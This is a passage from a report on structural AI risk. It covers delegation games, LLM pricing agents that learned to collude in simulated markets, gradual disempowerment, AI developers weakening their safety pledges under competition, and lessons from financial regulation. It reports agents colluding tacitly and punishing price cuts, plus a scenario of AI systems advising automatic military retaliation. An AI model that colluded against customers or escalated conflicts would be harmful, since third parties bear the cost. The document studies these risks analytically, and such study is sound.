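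Carl Shulman, who sided with Christiano, pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produce about two-fifths of the world's output, by his figures, and already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders in time, he argued, and there would be few enough leaders to strike a deal. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't. Critch put the chance of human extinction from a race to give up control at 10% or more this century.

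Christiano's objection is strong against the story's ending, because shareholders also need oxygen, but weaker against harms that shareholders can avoid. A company can serve its owners perfectly while poisoning a river in another country. However faithful AI chief executives become, they would not be working for people who own no shares.

### Asking AI systems to solve cooperation

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, shared Christiano's doubts and suggested a solution. If AI systems reliably served their own principals, people could ask them to design more cooperative systems. The existing systems would have a reason to become cooperative themselves, even if they saw only a small chance that others would do the same.

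The earlier payoff table for two developers shows why a small chance could be enough. Suppose one developer's system commits to being cautious if and only if the rival's system has verifiably made the same commitment. It still gets 1 against a reckless rival, because it stays reckless too, but it gets 3 instead of 1 against a system with the same commitment. If there is a 5% chance of meeting such a system, the commitment raises the average payoff by 0.1, and it doesn't lower the payoff in either case.

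This calculation assumes that each side can check the other's commitment. A system that only pretended to commit would get 5 and leave the honest one with 0. Kosoy's suggestion would therefore need commitment devices, or some way for rivals to inspect each other's systems.

Jesse Clifton, who also took part in the discussion, worried that an AI system could be loyal and still bargain badly. In his scenario, two governments hand military decisions to AI systems that have done well at other work. The systems sincerely advise each government to threaten automatic retaliation, and the leaders agree. Something triggers the retaliation, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop it. Shulman answered that such powerful systems should be able to foresee the danger, and that leaders would be unlikely to hand over control irreversibly to systems that couldn't. Clifton replied that leaders might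 misjudge their systems, and that if they judged correctly, it might be because researchers had already studied cooperation between AI systems and built tests for it.

Kosoy may be right in the long run, but AI systems might become good enough to delegate to before they become good at cooperating. In the meantime, competitors could make commitments that are hard to undo.

### Two cars and two roads

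Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, model this dispute mathematically. In a delegation game, each principal has one AI agent, and only the agents act. Every combination of actions has two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the principals. Control fails when an agent does not do what its principal wants. Cooperation fails when the agents work badly together, even if each serves its principal.

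In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn and a beach road. A car's payoff is 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beach road. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beach road.

| | Car 2 takes the autobahn | Car 2 takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes the autobahn | Car 1 gets 3, car 2 gets 3 | Car 1 gets 6, car 2 gets 2 |
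| Car 1 takes the beach road | Car 1 gets 2, car 2 gets 6 | Car 1 gets 0, car 2 gets 0 |

Suppose the passengers' payoffs are the same as their cars', so both cars are faithful. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does (3 instead of 2 if the other car takes it too, 6 instead of 0 if it doesn't). Both therefore take it, without making a mistake or disobeying anyone, and the passengers get 3 each. They would have averaged 4 if the cars had split up.

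Unlike the two reckless developers, the passengers would not both gain from the better outcome, because whoever took the beach road would get 2 instead of 3. But they could take turns and each average 4. Or the passenger on the autobahn could pay the other 2, which would leave both with 4 on every trip.

Now suppose that the second passenger loves the sea and values the beach road at 6 and the autobahn at 2, but the car still chooses for speed. Both cars again take the autobahn, so the first passenger gets 3 and the second gets −1, an average of 1. If the second car becomes faithful, it takes the beach road and both passengers get 6. Repairing delegation would therefore clear the traffic jam in this case but not in the previous one, even though the two jams would look the same to an observer.

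### Four things that can go wrong

Sourbut and colleagues divide both control and cooperation into alignment (what the agents prefer) and capability (how well they pursue it). This gives four measures, each from 0 to 1. The last column applies them to the two faithful cars.

| Measure | What it compares | The two cars |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences with its own principal's | 1 for each car |
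| Individual capability | What an agent achieves with the best and worst it could achieve, given what the others do | 1 for each car |
| Collective alignment | Each agent's preferences with the welfare of the whole group | About 0.35 |
| Collective capability | The agents' result with the worst equilibrium and the best possible average | 0 |

Sourbut and colleagues put every set of payoffs on a common scale before comparing preferences, so doubling all of an agent's payoffs makes no difference. Individual alignment ranges from 0, when agent and principal have opposite preferences, to 1, when their preferences are identical. The cars' collective alignment is low because each car's payoff is highest when it has the autobahn to itself. Their collective capability is 0 because they do no better than the equilibrium. If they split up on half of their trips and met on the autobahn on the other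 half, they would average 3.5 and their collective capability would be 0.5.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are mathematically independent. If you fix any three, you can still find a game in which the fourth takes any value you like. Perfect obedience therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation. In practice the four may be correlated, since an engineer who makes an agent better at planning may also make it better at negotiating.

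### What perfect control can leave behind

The cars lose only 1 point each, but faithful agents can lose far more. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even in a game with two players and two actions, perfect control can lead to a single equilibrium in which the loss is arbitrarily close to the whole range of possible payoffs. Suppose two cautious agents get 99 each and two reckless ones get 1 each, while a lone reckless agent gets 100 and its cautious rival gets 0. Whatever the other does, each agent gains a point by being reckless, so both choose recklessness and get 1 instead of 99. That loss is 98% of the range from 0 to 100, compared with 40% in the earlier table for two developers.

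Giving the agents almost the same preferences doesn't solve the problem either. In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Both agents mainly want the lower number to be high, so their collective alignment is above 0.9. Yet if both name 100, either one can gain a point by naming 99. The other then does better with 98. The same incentive to undercut applies at every number above 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games collective alignment can approach 1 while the loss approaches the whole range.

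Their main theorem puts an upper limit on how much the principals can lose on average, compared with the best outcome available to them. With the symbols slightly simplified, it is:

loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) × Σ *m*(1 − *IA*) + *r*[(*E* − *M*) + (1 − *CC*)(*B* − *E*)] + *R*

- The first term is the loss from misalignment. *IA* is an agent's individual alignment, *m* is how much is at stake for its principal, *n* is the number of principals, and *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures the distance between preferences.
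- *E* − *M* is the loss from agents' individual mistakes. *E* is the agents' average payoff in the worst equilibrium when none of them makes mistakes, and *M* is the same figure given the mistakes they do make.
- (1 − *CC*)(*B* − *E*) is the loss from poor cooperation. *B* is the best average the agents could reach, and *CC* is their collective capability.
- *r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units.
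- *R* is a remainder for agents that weigh the principals' interests wrongly against one another. If one car treats its passenger's small delay as a disaster, it is still faithful, but a deal between the cars will favour that passenger too much.

For the two faithful cars, the first term is 0 because *IA* is 1. They make no mistakes, so *E* and *M* are both 3. *B* is 4, *CC* is 0, *r* is 1 and *R* is 0. The limit is therefore 4 − 3 = 1, which equals the passengers' loss. Perfect control removes the first two kinds of loss but not the third. If the cars learn to take turns, *CC* rises to 1 and the third disappears too.

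### Testing the measures on random games

Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one of the four measures at a time, holding the others at 0.9, and the principals' welfare rose with each. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in such small games. The general pattern also held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theorem's limit became less precise. Real conflicts are not random games, so a government can't use these results to decide which of the four problems to work on first.

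Alignment is also easier to measure than capability. Observers can estimate alignment by comparing the agents' payoffs with the principals' over a sample of outcomes. To estimate capability, they also need to know what the agents could have achieved, so they have to observe the agents both alone and together. A developer might therefore show convincingly that its agent shares its customers' aims without knowing how the agent will behave among rivals.

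The model gives each principal one agent and lets only the agents act, so it leaves out committees that share a system, companies with many agents, and people who approve an agent's actions. It also measures cooperation regardless of its source. The two cars could negotiate over a radio link, or the city could charge a toll of 2 for the autobahn. With the toll, a car in the jam gets 1 but could get 2 on the beach road, so the cars take different roads. Either method would raise *CC*. The theorem supports Critch's claim that control is not enough, but it can't show whether engineers or governments should provide what else is needed.

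### Petrol stations and learning algorithms

The delegation game counts only the principals' welfare, but agents that cooperate well can still harm other people. Pricing software is the best-studied case. Sellers usually want more profit, so software that raises profit serves them faithfully, even though customers pay more.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested programs that learned by trial and error which prices were most profitable. Without communicating, the programs consistently learned to charge more than competing sellers normally would. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones. This resembles the repeated game between two states, in which the fear of retaliation sustains an agreement.

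In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They identified which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices. Stations with no local competitor did not increase their margins after adopting the software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. An earlier working paper by Assad estimated a 28% rise in two-station markets where both had adopted it.

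One station that went back to setting prices by hand might therefore undo the price increase in its own town, so this local harm may fail the strict one-actor test. But neither station has a reason to go back, and one station's decision would not affect prices elsewhere in the country.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can reach high prices without the long training that older pricing programs needed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the rival being a computer.

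Prices settled above the competitive level under both of the prompts tested. One prompt repeated the importance of profit and led to profits close to a monopoly's. The other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and led to lower prices. When the agents' plans mentioned price wars, they nearly always aimed to avoid them. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. In a later, August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

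Collusion may be harder when sellers differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers' instructions, information and number, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents, told to maximise long-run profit | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
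| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Using different AI companies' models gives customers less protection. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied four sellers that used cheap versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek in various combinations. Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.33 and the monopoly price about 2.05. When all four charged the monopoly price, any one of them could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round by undercutting the others, so each had a strong incentive to do so.

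Even so, in markets where all four sellers were the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and they lost customers. Mixed markets were no less collusive on average, although the market with one seller of each kind was less collusive. Gemini tended to hold prices up, but in mixed markets it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took its customers. If a court made only the seller that led prices upwards pay, it would therefore miss the sellers that gained most.

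The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Keppo and colleagues also found that pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, with prices still 21% above the competitive level. Differences in what sellers want and know seem to matter more than which company made the model. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) mathematically analyse the opposite case, in which relying on the same model helps two sellers collude.

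How a seller sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested sellers of identical goods, for whom standard theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents that saw their rivals' full price history and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries and updated their pricing only once every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive level when they faced agents of the same kind. The second design is also cheaper to run, so some sellers might choose it without being required to. But a seller that expects to earn more from high prices has little reason to do so. A regulator who checked only the model and its instructions would miss the difference between the two designs.

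Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. Lee reports that *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared a ban written into the prompt with outside enforcement in simulated two-company markets. Only the enforcement reduced collusion. However, Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion, so the evidence on prompts is mixed.

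Most of these results come from simulated markets with a few sellers and no new competitors. In real markets, customers, managers and competition authorities may push prices down. Still, the experiments come close to the case Christiano asked about, because the agents mostly did what their owners told them. Making the agents more faithful to sellers would not help customers.

### Losing influence to obedient systems

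*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), whose co-author Krueger also co-wrote the delegation scheme, extends the argument from markets to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. A government that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less.

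If AI systems did most of the work, other governments could end up in the same position. Companies would replace staff with AI to keep up with competitors, and governments would tax AI profits instead of wages. People might become richer for a time while losing their say over what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen even if every AI system did what it was told.

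Christiano and Shulman would presumably answer that honest AI advisers would warn people in time. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a warning would be enough, because those who hold power in one part of society can use it to gain power in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder for voters to stop them.

As a remedy, the state could tax AI companies and share the money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift people's dependence from the economy to the state. Workers have some power over a government that needs their taxes. If AI companies funded the government and people lived on its payments, they would lose that power and the government would gain power over them. Income support might still be much better than poverty, but people would need ways to defend their political rights that don't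 depend on their value as workers.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest four kinds of response:

- Researchers could measure the loss of influence, for example by tracking how many major company decisions are made mainly by AI.
- Governments could limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue.
- People could gain more influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for their interests.
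- Researchers could study how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests, which they call "ecosystem alignment".

Kulveit and colleagues expect the limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps. Companies will try harder to get around a limit the more profit it costs them, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't. The other proposals are less developed, and they admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

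### Resistance before people lose their leverage

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such accounts treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers. They describe feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it. People who expect to lose their work or their freedom often organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier groups.

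Countries also differ. The European Union has stronger worker protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds, with reversals and perhaps violent conflict, rather than cause the uniform global decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default future, but it is less reassuring about the danger itself. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and different national rules can increase the pressure on the strictest countries. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about automation, that leverage will shrink as AI takes over more of the work, so resistance is likely to achieve most while employers still need the people who resist.

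## Whether each kind of remedy works without the other

In Critch's story, company boards cut back their own oversight because their rivals did, and Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps. What companies have actually done is better evidence than either. In their safety frameworks, AI developers promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when they find them. They first made these promises voluntarily, and in 2025 and 2026 several loosened or qualified them, giving competition as a reason.

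### Pledges that depend on competitors

In its 2023 framework, Anthropic committed to stop training a model if it became dangerously capable before the company had adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

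The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the decision to give up the pledge to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet, so it gave up the pledge in anticipation of the pressure.

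Competition was only one of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the US government had lost interest in safety rules, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. A company that dropped its promises only because they were burdensome would also have an incentive to blame its rivals.

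Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises that depend on what competitors do. These promises concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as its lead lasts |
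| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To match or exceed those safeguards, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor is reckless | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The second promise resembles Kosoy's suggestion that a system should commit to caution if its rival verifiably does the same. But it requires strong evidence about every competitor. If there were four competitors, all careful, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have the evidence it needs only 41% of the time. And structural risk is greatest in a close race against a reckless rival, which no specific promise covers.

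Other developers have similar provisions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind (2025) called the security of advanced models a "collective-action problem". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company count weak safeguards on similar public models as a reason to accept the risk of releasing its own.

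*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found such comparisons in the frameworks of at least six companies. It also traced how Anthropic's exception grew before the 2026 rewrite. In 2023 the company would loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could do so if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

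### Whether matching a careless rival adds risk

Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued that if a dangerous model is already available, weaker safeguards on a second one add little risk. This is most plausible when a criminal needs only one model, for instance to get help with a weapon. Even then, Williams and colleagues point out that someone might combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than they could with either alone.

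The argument fails for harms that grow with the number of users. Suppose a chatbot with weak safeguards gives dangerous medical advice to 100 in every million users, and one with strong safeguards to 10 in every million. If a careful company and a careless one have 10 million users each, 1,100 people get dangerous advice. If the careful company weakens its safeguards to match its rival's, the number rises to 2,000.

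A company may also misjudge its rival, because developers keep some safeguards secret and struggle to measure the abilities of their own models, let alone someone else's. Williams and colleagues worry that small concessions could accumulate unnoticed, or that one defector could lead many companies to loosen their safeguards at once. Ten successive decisions that each raised the risk by 5% might each look acceptable, but together they would raise it by 63%.

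OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival would limit this decline, because its safeguards could fall towards those of the least careful developer but not below them. That developer would still determine how far everyone else could lower their safeguards.

### What happened to the promises

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment, across 12 revisions. Among existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had illustrated one threshold with a doubling of progress. It replaced that threshold with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

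The same revisions added 173 commitments. When these additions are included, just under half of all material changes weakened or removed a commitment. So the frameworks grew even though developers weakened or removed many existing commitments.

These figures don't show that competition caused the loosening. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that a company might simplify its public document while improving its internal practice, or discover that an old commitment was badly designed. The coding is also open to question, because Claude models helped with the first pass and ran the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the commitments independently.

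The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, with some citing conditions that depended on competitors. The institute campaigns for stronger AI regulation, and Krueger sat on its review panel, but the companies' own documents support the general point.

Secrecy makes conditional promises harder to keep. Developers published some account of their changes for eight of the revisions that Zhu traced. A reader relying on those accounts would have missed 64% of the material changes, or 30% if a vague mention counts as enough, and would have been more likely to miss a weakened commitment than a strengthened one. A company that wants to match its competitors' caution therefore has to read every version line by line, and it still won't know whether those competitors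 do what they promise.

### Safeguards that customers want

Competition can also reward safety. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company known for safety may earn a "trust premium" from customers, business partners and job applicants. Anthropic hoped its 2023 framework would start a "race to the top". By its own account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also built filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. However, Anthropic attributes these changes to its example and gives no evidence that customers demanded them.

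Anthropic kept its own filters in the 2026 rewrite and promises to maintain or improve them. It had found that it could run them at a reasonable cost, whereas the pledge it dropped would have required future safeguards whose cost nobody knew. A company can probably keep a safeguard it can afford for a long time without help from the law, but this becomes difficult when caution means giving up a lead.

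Protection against copyright claims is a better example of customer demand. Business customers feared that artists and authors would sue them for using AI-generated material. In June 2023 Adobe offered to cover such claims, followed by Microsoft in September, Google in October and OpenAI in November. Microsoft's offer applied only to customers who used the filters built into its products, so it also encouraged the use of a technical safeguard. Customers wanted this protection because they might have had to pay the damages themselves. Pedestrians, patients and investors harmed by someone else's AI agent have no contract in which to negotiate similar protection.

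Some customers want fewer limits. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, which it had made after employees objected to a Pentagon project. Two senior executives cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" (Fortune, 2025). According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also reversed bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026 and began seeking defence partnerships. In these cases, loosening a restriction gave the companies access to a large customer.

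### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts how serious this pressure is. They ran a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and participants estimated severity only for those within their expertise.

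For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy. Participants gave one set of estimates assuming no new AI safeguards and another assuming that companies and governments made "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks.

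| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The estimate for competition fell by more than half, so the experts may consider it easier to address than the other risks in the table. But the second scenario assumes that companies and governments will act, and competition is one of the main reasons they might not.

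The experts also rated AI governance failure as severe. Their average estimates for competition and governance failure were both between 14% and 17% without new safeguards. Saeri and colleagues warn that the two problems could reinforce each other. The experts gave developers and governments the most responsibility for reducing risk, but developers under pressure may lobby governments for weaker rules.

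The percentages are averages of opinion. Specialists in AI risk tend to expect extreme outcomes more often than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be especially worried. Competition was not among the five most common answers when all the participants chose their top three concerns. Saeri and colleagues did not specify what the pragmatic efforts were or ask which would work, so the study can't show whether to spend money on better oversight or on changing incentives.

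### A disclosure law without a list of changes

A rule may also achieve little if nobody can check compliance. When large developers materially change a framework, California's transparency law requires them to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the justification need not list what changed. In Zhu's data, readers could not have identified 60% of material changes in the three revisions completed before the law took effect, or 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but they show no sign of improvement.

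The technical solution already exists in the form of a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. For one of Anthropic's revisions, Zhu found that the redline showed all five material changes, while two shorter summaries published with it omitted two. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. This would take very little effort. Financial regulators have needed much more elaborate tools, so their experience is a harder test of whether incentive rules can work alone.

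### The flash crash and its reforms

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' algorithms rapidly traded the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% for the day, though it recovered most of the sudden drop within about 20 minutes. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash.

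US regulators published this account that September. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash, and people still dispute how much those orders mattered. But the fund's algorithm had followed its instructions, and the damage came from its interaction with the other algorithms. The futures price stopped falling after the exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds.

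The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then approved or ordered three main reforms:

| Reform | Approved or ordered | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| Trading pauses when a stock's price moves too far too fast | June 2010 | June 2010, with a stronger version from April 2013 |
| Pre-trade controls that block orders above set limits or apparent errors | November 2010 | July 2011 |
| An audit trail that follows every order across all US stock exchanges | July 2012 | Brokers began reporting in June 2020 |

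Exchanges and brokers could introduce the first two fairly quickly because every order already passed through their computers. The audit trail needed a new database that could handle billions of records a day. The exchanges missed their November 2017 deadline, and brokers started reporting ten years after the crash. Until then, regulators had the legal power to demand an audit trail but still had to piece together trading across markets from separate sets of records.

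The new controls also caused problems. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses interrupted trading in 471 stocks and funds. Traders then struggled to value funds because some of the shares the funds held had stopped trading.

There hasn't been another crash quite like that of 2010, but this doesn't prove that the reforms worked, since trading has changed in many other ways. The comparison with AI is also limited. Orders to buy shares have a standard format and go through a few exchanges, which can pause trading and cancel mistaken trades. AI agents act through millions of websites and programs, with no common place to stop them, and some of the harm they do, such as leaking a medical record, can't be undone.

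### Knight Capital

The pre-trade controls had been compulsory for a year when Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. On 1 August 2012 the firm began using new software that staff had installed on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained an abandoned program, and the new software reused the switch that turned that program on. While handling 212 customer orders, the abandoned program made about four million unwanted trades in 154 stocks.

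Knight had limits on orders, but they applied before the orders reached the faulty server. No control compared the orders entering the server with those leaving it, and the firm had not linked its overall capital limit to an automatic stop. Trading pauses helped little because the prices of most affected shares did not move far enough to trigger one.

Knight's staff also failed to act on 97 emails that mentioned the error, which the company's system sent before the market opened. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old program on those as well.

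Knight could hardly have had a stronger incentive to prevent this. It bore almost the entire loss and needed a $400 million rescue within days. The SEC later fined it $12 million, a small sum by comparison. Higher fines would have added little incentive, because the company already stood to lose nearly everything. It lacked a check in the right place and a quick way to stop the server.

The Knight case is less informative about structural risk, because Knight alone could have prevented the loss by installing its software properly. The loss also appeared in Knight's own accounts the same day. Harm from an AI agent may fall on someone else and take months to notice. The company would then have less incentive to prevent the harm and less information about it.

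### Legal entity identifiers

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out who had dealt with which of its many subsidiaries. Governments responded by creating the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that identifies one company worldwide. The largest economies endorsed the system in 2012. A company could get a code voluntarily, but it was much more useful to regulators and trading partners than to the company that paid for it.

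The codes spread when companies needed them to trade. American and European rules on reporting derivatives created the first wave between 2012 and 2014. From 3 January 2018, European investment firms could no longer trade for a company that lacked a code, a policy known as "no LEI, no trade". The number of codes rose from about half a million to about a million during 2017. Even so, too few clients were ready, so in December European regulators allowed a six-month grace period for those who had supplied the documents needed to apply.

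Few companies had a reason to register without the rule requiring investment firms to ask for their codes, and the firms would have had no reliable code to ask for without the registry. Agent IDs face the same difficulty, because a registry and a rule requiring its use would each depend on the other.

The rule was less effective at keeping the information current. Companies have to renew their codes every year, but a large minority have let them lapse. Registration figures also don't show that trading became safer.

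Identifying AI agents would be harder than identifying companies. A company usually exists for years and already appears in a public register, while a user can start a thousand copies of an agent in a minute and delete them an hour later. Europe could also enforce its rule through investment firms it already supervised, but many of the websites that AI agents visit have no such supervisor.

### The chip-card liability shift

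Chip cards are a clear example of liability and technology working together. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a criminal who copies the card's data cannot make a working duplicate. Britain had used chip cards widely for about a decade before the United States caught up. Until then, when someone used a counterfeit card in an American shop, the bank that had issued the real card usually bore the loss, so the shop had little reason to buy a chip reader.

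From 1 October 2015, the card networks put the loss on whichever side had not adopted chips. If a bank had issued a chip card and the shop could not read the chip, the shop would normally pay. Visa counted 392,000 American shops that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and about 3.7 million by 2019. It reported that losses from counterfeit cards at shops that had upgraded were 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Large data thefts at Target and Home Depot had already encouraged shops and banks to change, so the liability shift may not explain all of the improvement.

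Criminals moved to places where chips did not help. According to the Federal Reserve, the losses changed as follows between 2015 and 2016:

| Type of card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |

Total losses therefore rose by about $400 million. Online shops were generally already paying for fraudulent purchases, so they had the incentive that physical shops had lacked. But a chip is useless when a customer types in a card number, and online shops feared that extra identity checks would drive away honest customers. Liability alone did not give them a cheap and convenient way to stop the fraud.

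The networks also had to wait for the technology at petrol stations, where replacing pumps was slow and expensive. They postponed the liability shift there from October 2017 to October 2020, and then to April 2021.

Card networks can divide losses by contract among all their members, but no similar body connects AI developers with the people their systems harm. Card fraud also causes a clear monetary loss, and customers usually report it quickly. Most importantly, a payment record shows whether the shop read the card's chip, so the networks can assign a loss without judging who was careful. A record that someone approved an AI agent's payment would be much weaker evidence, because people approve nearly all such requests, including most of the dangerous ones.

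## Which remedies answer both explanations

Chip readers spread through American shops once the shops had both a way to stop fraud and a reason to pay for stopping it. A simple model, created for this report with invented numbers, illustrates why firms that use AI agents need the same combination.

### When a firm will review its agent

Suppose a firm's AI agent makes mistakes that cost the firm 10 a year and cost other people 90. The firm can pay someone to review the agent's work. Let *e* be the share of the harm that review prevents, *c* the yearly cost of review, and *p* the chance that victims trace the harm to the firm and make it pay. A firm that looks only at its own accounts will review the agent if

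*e* × (own harm + *p* × harm to others) > *c*

Review that costs 20 and prevents half of the harm is worthwhile for society, because it prevents 50 in harm. But if *p* is 0.1, it saves the firm only 0.5 × (10 + 9) = 9.5, so the firm skips it. If *p* is 0.6, it saves the firm 32, so the firm pays for it. Review saves the firm more than it costs only when *p* is above one third.

| What review saves the firm | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.6 |
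|---|---|---|---|
| Perfunctory review (*e* = 0.1) | 1 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Ordinary review (*e* = 0.5) | 5 | 9.5 | 32 |
| Review with better tools (*e* = 0.8) | 8 | 15.2 | 51.2 |

If the firm never pays for harm to others, better tools alone save it 8, so it will use them only if they cost less than 8. Even a flawless reviewer would save it no more than its own loss of 10. Some tools are that cheap, and Anthropic kept the filters it could run at a reasonable cost. But better tools and liability work best together. With the better tools, the firm starts reviewing once *p* passes one sixth instead of one third.

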